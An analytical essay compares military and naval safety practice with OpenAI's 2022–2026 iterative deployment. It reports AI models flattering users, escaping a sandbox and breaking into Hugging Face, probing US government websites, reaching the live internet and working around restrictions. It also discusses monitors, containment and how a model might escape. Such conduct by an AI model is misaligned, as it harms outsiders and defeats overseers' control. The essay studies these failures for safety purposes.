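The military can test one version of a conventional weapon and keep it, but companies that make commercial AI models often run them on their own or a cloud provider's computers and replace them every few months. The supplier also decides during training what the model will refuse to do.

This became a legal dispute when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a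 security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation made under a different law, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's worry about changes during use is reasonable. A commander who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that it will behave as it did in testing. If the supplier changed the model, even to improve it, the test results would be weaker evidence of how it will behave. Switching it off during an operation could get people killed, so stopping may not lead to a safe state, as it does on a carrier's flight deck.

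But the worry also applies to other suppliers besides Anthropic. Lockheed says it has sent software updates over the air to the Aegis combat systems of Navy ships at sea. Any supplier with that kind of access could in principle do harm with it, whatever its views on surveillance. The usual remedy is to control the access. The military could run a fixed copy of a model on its own computers and accept a new version only after testing it, as NASA did with the frozen Falcon 9. The supplier then couldn't change or withdraw the model without permission.

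A fixed copy would not settle the whole dispute, because it would still reflect the supplier's choices in training. It would also create a new danger, because Anthropic's engineers know more about Claude's faults than anyone at the Pentagon and keep discovering new ones. If they found that the model could be tricked into revealing secrets, the military's copy would stay vulnerable until someone there had tested and installed the fix. F-35 officials have already faced the difficulty of depending on a contractor for technical knowledge. They named data rights as one of the obstacles to building a shared digital record of the aircraft's design.

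The Pentagon's policies conflict on this point. Its AI strategy calls for the newest commercial models within 30 days, which means suppliers make frequent changes, but its lawyers have persuaded a court that a supplier's influence over its own model is a threat. The military could have new models and control over them if it had enough independent testers to examine each version before accepting it, but it has halved the staff of the office best placed to oversee the testing.

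## Patriot missile batteries and the Navy's submarine safety programme

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is a radar and missile system that can select a target and fire unless someone stops it. The Army relied on crews to catch the computer's mistakes but trained them to trust it. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, began in 1963, and the Navy has never lost a submarine certified under it. The programme focused on the failures that sink submarines and made it very hard for anyone to take shortcuts in preventing them.

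### Two aircraft that the computer took for missiles

Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, the rules also allowed crews to fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The computer classified the Tornado as one of these missiles, and the crew fired at it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the Patriot system waits for an operator to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator intervenes in automatic mode. After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted an extra check before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

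A Patriot missile shot down the F-18 under this new procedure. Electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile activated its seeker as it neared the expected target, found no ballistic missile, and locked on to the F-18. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

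Commanders had added a sensible safeguard during a war, but it changed the meaning of a familiar order, much as Knight Capital's programmers had changed the meaning of an old flag. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought this recommendation relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what they were trained to do.

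They also had very little time. Hawley writes that a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complex for people to take part in each step. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence school, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### How an accurate system became dangerous

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the 30 days of fighting. Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles and, by mistake, two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The two mistakes amount to a low error rate of about one in 20,500 flights, but they made up 18% of the system's 11 engagements.

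If an enemy fired 500 missiles while friendly aircraft flew only 1,000 missions, the same error rate would put about one engagement in 10,000 against a friendly aircraft. Two events are too few to establish the rate precisely, but the example shows why trusting the same software could be right in one war and wrong in another. The board concluded that Patriot's automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq.

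Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would be at risk. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the mode. Crews began using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because semi-automatic operation was too slow. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. The Army still became more confident in the system, and then cut crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an investigator later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

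Other safeguards were weak too. The equipment aircraft carried to identify themselves electronically as friendly performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Data links were so patchy that a battery's crew could have little besides their own computer to show them what was in the sky.

The board wanted to give operators more control over the system, while Hawley put more weight on the knowledge they would need to use that control. Before 2003, training consisted largely of rote drills, so operators could carry out procedures but had little practice questioning the computer. The Army later taught them to question the computer's classifications, but it barely lengthened the training and still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. When Hawley wrote in 2017, similar mistakes still occurred in tests of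 new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

Hawley argues that even well-trained people are very bad at watching a machine that almost always works and then taking over at the right moment. He still supports automatic operation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm human operators. Switching off automation also carries risks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, but permission often could not have arrived in time to stop one.

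### Faster updates and better-prepared crews

Patriot's history also supports the case for agile development. In 1991 a battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that a timing error grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A faster update, or an order to restart the computer regularly, would probably have given the soldiers a better chance.

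*Machine Failing* argues that research on military accidents focuses too much on the people operating a system, although developers have already made most of the important safety decisions. It recommends agile development so that operators can influence the design early. Hawley agrees, and criticises the Pentagon's usual sequence as an "irreversible waterfall" in which realistic tests come too late to change much. *Machine Failing* supports its theory with three accidents and one favourable example, software that the military upgraded during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. That is thin evidence for updating weapons often, but Dhahran shows that leaving software unchanged can also be lethal.

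Paul Scharre, a former official who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes a different way to prepare crews in *Army of None* (2018). Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, can also fire automatically. But its crews decide before a mission which radar tracks the system may treat as threats and how much it may do by itself, and they rehearse with those settings. The automation then carries out the crew's choices, whereas Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few such choices.

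Aegis crews have made terrible mistakes too. In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Setting up a system in advance helps the crew predict what it will do, but they can still misread the situation.

### What SUBSAFE controls

On April 10, 1963, the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) told Congress what the Navy believes happened. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. At the last overhaul, a shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the condition that this did not delay the ship, and found 14% substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints could have been substandard.

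At least one joint probably gave way and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment to stop the flooding, and spray shorted the electrical systems, which shut down the reactor. The crew's last resort was to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture froze in the air pipes and blocked them.

Two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE to keep the sea out of its submarines and make sure a flooding submarine can return to the surface. Its rules cover only the structures and equipment needed for these purposes, which engineers list in "boundary books" for each class of submarine. NASA (2002), which studied the programme for lessons it could use in spaceflight, reports that the Navy manages fires, weapons and reactors under separate rules. SUBSAFE's staff are not responsible for whether a submarine completes its mission.

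Inside the boundary, every part needs "objective quality evidence", such as test results and signed welding records. If a record is missing, the Navy won't certify the submarine, however good the work was. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2011 book by Nancy Leveson, notes that SUBSAFE does not use estimated probabilities of failure, because they are usually impossible to verify. NASA's limit of one lost crew in 270 flights would therefore not count as evidence under SUBSAFE.

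Anyone who works inside the boundary after certification must record what they did and show that they restored the equipment to its approved condition. Inspections continue throughout a submarine's life, and the Navy can forbid the submarine to dive if the crew or shipyard misses one.

Three separate authorities must agree before a submarine goes to sea.

| Authority | Responsibility | Limit on its power |
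|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Cost, schedule and delivery | Can't waive a safety requirement or trade it for something else |
| Technical authority | Technical standards, and any exceptions to them | Doesn't manage the programme's budget or schedule |
| Safety and quality office | Audits, and checks that the work meets the standards | Doesn't set the technical standards |

Any of them can halt certification until the others have resolved its concern. This arrangement is stronger than the one NASA had before the Challenger accident, when nobody invited a safety representative to the decisive teleconference.

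The audits resemble INPO's inspections of nuclear plants. A team has 20 to 30 members, and about 80% of them come from other organisations that do SUBSAFE work, so they can take lessons back to their own workplaces. Once a year, staff watch a film about *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened. The training is meant to keep staff who have never seen a submarine sink aware of the danger.

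The Navy changed SUBSAFE's rules 37 times in the first 11 years, or about once every three and a half months, and later redrew the boundary as equipment improved. But a programme manager could not make such a change alone to meet a deadline.

### The record, and what it can prove

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by the time Sullivan testified 40 years later. It lost one, *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. At the old rate, the chance of so few losses would have been about one in 40,000, so luck is a very poor explanation for the drop.

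SUBSAFE is a better explanation, but the Navy also replaced older types of submarine with nuclear ones and gained decades of experience in building them. The figures don't show how much each change contributed. The loss of *Scorpion*, which had no SUBSAFE certificate, is weak evidence for the programme. Sullivan also told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss, and if that is right, the missing certificate made no difference.

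A more specific test came in 2005, when the *San Francisco* hit an underwater mountain. One crew member died, but the hull did not flood and the submarine surfaced and returned to port. Preventing collisions was outside SUBSAFE's purpose, but the parts it controlled worked after severe damage.

In the mid-1980s, reviewers of the submarine safety programme found that past success had made staff complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. This was an early stage of the drift that Vaughan found at NASA. The Navy, which had previously audited only individual submarines, responded by auditing whole organisations, including its own headquarters. The Challenger accident added urgency, but the Navy had not lost a certified submarine when it made this change.

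Most of this evidence comes from people with some reason to present SUBSAFE favourably. Sullivan was responsible for its technical requirements, and the Navy reviewed NASA's report for accuracy. The comparison with Patriot also can't prove that the Navy's methods would have prevented the shootdowns. Water pressure is a familiar hazard that is easy to identify, while a Patriot crew has to identify moving objects with incomplete information. The Navy can also keep a doubtful submarine in port, but a battery that holds fire may let a missile through. The comparison is more useful as a source of designs that others can test.

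### Decision aids that change often

A possible lesson from SUBSAFE is to control a few hazards strictly so that engineers can change everything else more freely. The Navy has not measured how much freedom this creates, but the reasoning is sound if the strict controls cover the right hazards.

If an AI model helped a missile crew identify aircraft, engineers could update it every week and keep it from controlling the launcher. A separate, simpler program would block the launcher from firing at anything that identified itself as friendly or was flying in a corridor reserved for returning aircraft. Changing that program would require new evidence and independent approval, as work on a submarine's hull does.

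Patriot's history shows two weaknesses in this design. The friendly-aircraft signals were unreliable, so the simple program would have needed better information than crews had in 2003. Even with that information, it might not have saved the F-18, because the computer had classified its target as a ballistic missile, and checking that target would not have revealed the jet nearby. The program would also have had to check what else the Patriot missile might home in on.

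If the screen shows "hostile missile" and the operator has no other information, the model's output in effect determines the decision, even though a human makes it. The model then belongs inside the boundary, under the same strict control as the launcher, and engineers can no longer update it freely. The model can stay outside the boundary only if the crew has independent evidence and enough time to use it.

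The Patriot lesson about retraining is harder to apply when software changes frequently. If each update required two days of training, monthly updates would take 24 days a year and weekly updates 104, or about 40% of an operator's working days. The Pentagon also wants to field new commercial models within 30 days, which makes this worse, and crews might be learning a model that engineers were about to replace.

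A less demanding method would be to run the new version in the background alongside the old one and train crews on the cases where they disagree. A minor update might then need only a short briefing. But the comparison can't reveal problems that never came up during the trial or mistakes that both versions make, so crews would still need regular practice with misleading tracks and unfamiliar situations. If they could not keep up, commanders would have to slow the updates or let the aid do less.

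### Can a general model have a hull?

A submarine's designers can list every pipe that passes through its hull, and replacing a galley stove doesn't weaken a weld in the engine room. General AI models can't be separated into parts this way. The same knowledge of biology may help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and retraining a model to improve one skill can alter others. Developers therefore can't isolate a dangerous part of a model, certify it, and freely change the rest.

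They can instead draw the boundary around the model and its connections to the outside world, such as its network access, passwords, payment accounts and laboratory equipment. Engineers can count these connections, remove unnecessary ones, and require evidence before anyone adds another.

Unlike seawater, which presses on every joint of a submarine, a capable model might search for the weakest point in its boundary. It could exploit an unknown software flaw or persuade an employee to give it access. OpenAI's agents have already found an unplanned way to communicate. Developers would therefore have to retest the boundary with each new version.

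Some harmful output also reaches users through the same channel as useful output. A chatbot that answers chemistry questions has to send text to its users, and one of them may be trying to make a weapon. A filter can block some answers, but it has to classify them by meaning. Certifying that it does this correctly is much harder than certifying that a valve is closed, so the comparison with a submarine's hull largely fails for this kind of harm.

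The other half of SUBSAFE, the ability to recover after water gets in, may be easier to adopt. Developers can prepare to stop a model, cancel its passwords and disconnect its equipment without knowing in advance why it will fail. *Thresher*'s ballast system failed at the depth where the crew needed it most, so developers should test these controls under the conditions in which they would need them, with many copies of the model running and some of the usual tools unavailable. Shutting down a model cannot retrieve instructions that a user has already copied.

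## OpenAI's iterative deployment, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and has since released a series of more capable models, using what it learns from each to improve its safeguards. This policy, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, applies agile development's central idea, learning from small releases, to safety. It worked fairly well for handling an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. However, OpenAI's most serious failures in 2026 happened during training and testing, when unreleased models got past the boundaries around them.

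### Why OpenAI releases models early

OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive in a single jump. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that, on this view, developers could only practise for this by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI did so with GPT-2, a language model that it at first declined to release for fear of misuse. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

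Public use shows what people do with a model, including misuse that no laboratory would think to test for. Gradual releases also give society time to adapt to each improvement, and they let a developer make mistakes while its models are still fairly weak. A company that worked in secret for ten years and then released only its last model would have to find all that model's faults at once, among users who had never seen anything like it.

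OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides the best evidence for the policy. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and gave some of its staff access under monitoring. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When engineers replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the first several weeks. The company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

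That conclusion is surely right, although the replay is weaker evidence that the repairs work, since the engineers designed them with those failures in mind. One of the original mistakes also could not be reversed. The model published a result that it had been instructed to share only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other people had already used it in their own work. In this case the leak did no obvious harm.

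OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also accepts that a future model may be too dangerous for general release, in which case it might limit the model to trusted users or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. It borrows from aerospace and nuclear power the idea of stacking several defences so that an accident would require all of them to fail. This works only if the defences fail independently, unlike the American early-warning lines, which all ran through one relay station.

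The weakest part of the argument is the step from gradual progress to gradual danger. A small improvement can lead a model to do something entirely new. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but the long-running model often kept trying until it found a way around. Anyone who had watched only the earlier models would have had little reason to expect this.

### The update that flattered its users

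On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too agreeable. In a passage quoted by the blogger lennxa in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI admitted that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this could affect people's mental health and encourage them to take risks.

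OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update had generally looked good. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. According to OpenAI, some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and no evaluation before release measured it.

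OpenAI relied on the numbers and released the update. Carl Franzen, a journalist at VentureBeat, reported that the company admitted overriding the testers because a broader group of users had responded well. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considered overriding them the biggest mistake in the affair.

The A/B test was a staged release, but it couldn't detect the model's flattery. Many people enjoy flattery, so the fault probably improved the ratings, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI blamed the behaviour on training the model too heavily on users' feedback. The company was therefore using users' approval to check for a fault that users' approval had helped to cause. CrowdStrike made a similar mistake when it wrote a validator with the same wrong number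 of fields as the file it was checking.

OpenAI acted quickly once users complained. Late on the Sunday after the release, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) as a temporary fix, then rolled ChatGPT back to the previous version. The rollback could not retract advice that people had already received. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If the update had reached all of them and pushed one in 100,000 into a harmful decision, that would be 5,000 people, and probably none of them would have appeared in the company's measurements.

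OpenAI promised to improve its training methods and add safeguards for honesty. More importantly, Franzen reports that it made problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality formal grounds for blocking a release, and conceded that numbers alone are sometimes a poor guide. This gave the testers' unease more weight, but they still had less authority than a sailor on an aircraft carrier, who can stop a landing.

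The episode is a fair example of iterative deployment working. Users noticed the fault within days, OpenAI could reverse it, and the company changed its rules. All of this depended on the fault being visible to the people it affected.

### Hugging Face and the August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted programs. The models then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Repeated testing is normally a safe kind of iteration, but this test harmed an outside company that had not agreed to take part.

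OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company immediately stopped running its most capable models in any research work where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely resume.

On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, might have "Critical" cybersecurity abilities. This is the highest level in the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, and it calls for safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. The framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

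On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards. A significant amount of work on Astra also stayed paused until engineers could move it to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

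OpenAI also disclosed that its monitoring had focused on models used by its own staff and on frontier training runs, leaving out some other runs that used tools. Under the new system, detectors examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

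This default puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. NASA failed to do this before Challenger and again with Starliner. But the deadlines are long for software. Together they could allow an hour to pass, longer than Knight Capital's trading disaster lasted.

The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference (the computing needed to run a model) it covers. If it covered half of OpenAI's inference, the company's total inference cost would rise by 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed what share of its computing it monitors. The expense is a good sign, since the redundancy on aircraft carriers was expensive too. But unless OpenAI discloses that share, outsiders couldn't tell if it later reduced the monitoring to save money.

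Axios also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Helen Toner, a former board member, thought the pause was a positive sign, and argued that labs should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of accepting a fixed delay. Several senior safety staff had recently left the company, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have followed them without a pause. Some staff may therefore want the pause, which would weaken the worry that pausing drives talented people to less careful competitors.

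### Ten days in September

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from that summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) gives two examples. At the Department of Education, agents found keys that developers use to obtain government data, but gathered only public information. Other agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI warned the agencies.

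Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a worse incident, in which it said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The company had given its staff 30 minutes to respond to alarms, but the public learned about the summer's events weeks later, and partly from outsiders. A delay like this would defeat the purpose of the near-miss reports that nuclear plants share through INPO.

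Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI announced another pause because of a separate incident on September 20. An agent in a training run had reached the live internet from an environment that should have given it only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for further gaps. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the emergency stop had also failed.

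A written safety case was useful here even though it was wrong, because it stated the assumptions the approval depended on. When one of them failed, OpenAI had a clear reason to stop work that relied on it. But that assumption concerned the model's surroundings, which should have been one of the easier things to guarantee.

The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI had already said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. This candid statement implies that the company expects more failures serious enough to stop work.

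During the same pause, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in safety tests. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected the views of British academics. The concerns were whether the model stayed within its task and authorisation, and whether it reported accurately to the user. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would expect a carmaker to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also warned that tests of one agent can't always predict how a group will behave, and pointed to the coordinated activity against Hugging Face.

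Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the cancellation but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He added that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily remove the problem's cause. This objection applies to OpenAI's method of turning incidents into tests. OpenAI found that improving its long-running model on tests drawn from real incidents also made the model behave better in use. That partly answers the objection, but the next serious failure may not resemble the previous ones.

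The cancellation compares well with the 2025 GPT-4o release, which OpenAI went ahead with despite its testers' doubts because the measurements looked good. Seventeen months later, the company had tests for the behaviour that worried it and was willing to cancel a launch over the results.

### Safety cases before training continues

On September 28, while the pause was in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

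Requiring a safety case during training as well as before release makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, because an unfinished model can already do damage. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings "emergent complexity". This admission is reasonable, but it is in tension with the company's argument for iterative deployment, because the more each level differs from the last, the less a developer can learn about the next model by releasing the current one.

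Writing for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that the industry should not rely on safety cases to control its speed. Under the scheme Westover considers, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, or else halt. One objection is that there are dangers even without deployment, because thieves could steal a model or the methods for building it. Westover compares the scheme to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

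OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this objection because they apply before a training run continues. They don't answer Westover's other main objection, that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly, even in theory, that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to sign off, and dangerous work could continue with official approval. The Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case, but the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe.

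Westover would rather start with a simple rule, such as a ban on doing AI research with models less than six months old. Outsiders could check a model's age much more easily than they could judge a long technical argument. The rule would hold back safe models as well as dangerous ones, and Westover proposes it only as a stopgap. A lab could sensibly do both, using a fixed delay to limit the pace and a safety case to find out what its safety depends on.

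### From training to release

On November 18, the company set out its new controls in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

| Stage | Main controls |
|---|---|
| Research and training | No live internet access; monitoring; a central system for halting work; continual attacks on the containment by OpenAI's strongest models |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | Tests of alignment, close monitoring, and a review before the model enters this stage |
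| Public release | Protection against misuse and misalignment at scale, and another review before release |

These controls cover more of a model's life cycle than OpenAI's earlier rules did. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* applied its procedures for catastrophic risk to released models, but only "in some cases" to models used internally.

The best-known number in the account is 35 seconds, the longest it should take to stop a research job's output after someone gives the order. But this covers only the last step. If the alert and the staff's investigation each took the full 30 minutes, the halt would make up about 1% of the total delay. OpenAI can save much more time by detecting problems sooner and letting the system act without waiting for a person, as it now does in one important case. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞,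 reports that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model in training reaching the internet.

Using strong models to attack the containment is a sensible way to find gaps as fast as a model might. It shares a weakness with other kinds of redundancy, since a model may miss the same gaps its human designers missed. A model trying to escape might also not report a gap it finds, so OpenAI still needs people and outside testers to look for gaps.

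These measures take time and money that a competitor might not spend. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and wants all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass agreed levels of capability. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said what the level should be or how a developer would pass the check.

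### Robinson's case for running AI like a nuclear plant

Two days after the September pause ended, news outlets reported that another member of OpenAI's safety staff, David Robinson, had resigned. Robinson, who had led the safety team's work on transparency, explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes the essay's central observation, that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error".

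Robinson argues that a method that relies on trial and error must sometimes fail, and that each failure can do more harm as AI becomes more capable, according to the summary in the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI安全部门员工辞职，呼吁采取核电级别的防护措施*. Robinson's example was OpenAI's inability to stop its AI from going rogue during tests. The proposed remedy is to work more like a nuclear plant, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen (2026), *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*), so that an ordinary human mistake cannot lead to a catastrophe. Robinson thinks the companies lack people who know how to do this, and writes in the essay that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do".

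Robinson described former colleagues as smart and hard-working, and blamed a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, also gives OpenAI's reply. A spokesperson said the company was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These improvements are relevant, but they don't answer Robinson's argument, because most of them followed failures, which is how successful trial and error works.

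The American news site Talking Points Memo was sceptical of Robinson as a witness, asking in the headline of *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* whether this is "our reliable narrator". Someone who has just resigned may well have a one-sided view of a former employer, so readers have reason to be cautious about Robinson's account of the company's level of care, which outsiders can't easily check. This possible bias has little bearing on the argument about trial and error, because anyone can test that argument.

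The claim that failures are certain is too strong. Suppose the first model in a series has a 10% chance of a serious failure, and the developer learns enough from each model to halve the chance for the next. Suppose also that each model could do ten times as much damage as the one before.

| Model | Chance of serious failure | Damage if it fails | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
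| 2 | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 100 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 1,000 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 0.625% | 10,000 | 62.5 |

If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one serious failure among the five models is only 18%, and it would stay below 20% however long the series continued, so failure is not guaranteed if the developer learns fast enough. But the expected damage rises fivefold with each model. To keep it level, the developer would have to make each model ten times less likely to fail than the last. Robinson's worry about scale is much stronger than the claim that failure is certain, and a developer could easily miss the danger because it would probably have had no serious failures.

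Robinson's point about expertise is about half right. Reactor operators hold regular emergency drills, so people with that background would probably have insisted on testing the emergency stop under realistic conditions before anyone needed it. They also know how to run a control room, investigate near misses and give staff clear authority to shut down, but not how to predict what a new model will do. Nuclear safety also developed partly through trial and error, since the industry founded INPO only after Three Mile Island.

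Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that Robinson also recommended copying aviation. Airlines became safe partly by investigating crashes, each of which was terrible but limited to the people on board and on the ground. AI companies can copy the investigations, but they can't assume their accidents will be as contained.

### What the record shows about staged deployment

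OpenAI's failures since 2025 came at very different stages of development, and a cautious public release would have helped with few of them.

| Failure | Where it appeared | OpenAI's response | Could a smaller public release have limited it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Public use | Rollback | Yes, with a measure that detected the harm |
| Long-running model's unwanted actions | Limited use by staff | Pause, new tests and monitoring | No, there was no public release |
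| Break-in at Hugging Face | Testing | Halt to risky research work, then case-by-case review | No |
| Agent on the live internet | Training | Pause of all similar work | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's failed safety tests | Tests before release | Cancelled launch | The launch never happened |

The most serious of these, the break-in at Hugging Face, happened before release. Staged deployment works by limiting how many people use a model, so it offers no protection when a model with no users yet reaches the outside world from a test environment.

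This supports Robinson's conclusion more than OpenAI's original argument. Iterative deployment was based on the assumption that the danger would start, or at least grow, when people began to use a model, so a developer could limit it by controlling access. By 2026, a single model could harm another company during a test. OpenAI did learn from its failures, as the theory predicts, but in the Hugging Face case the failure harmed an outsider.

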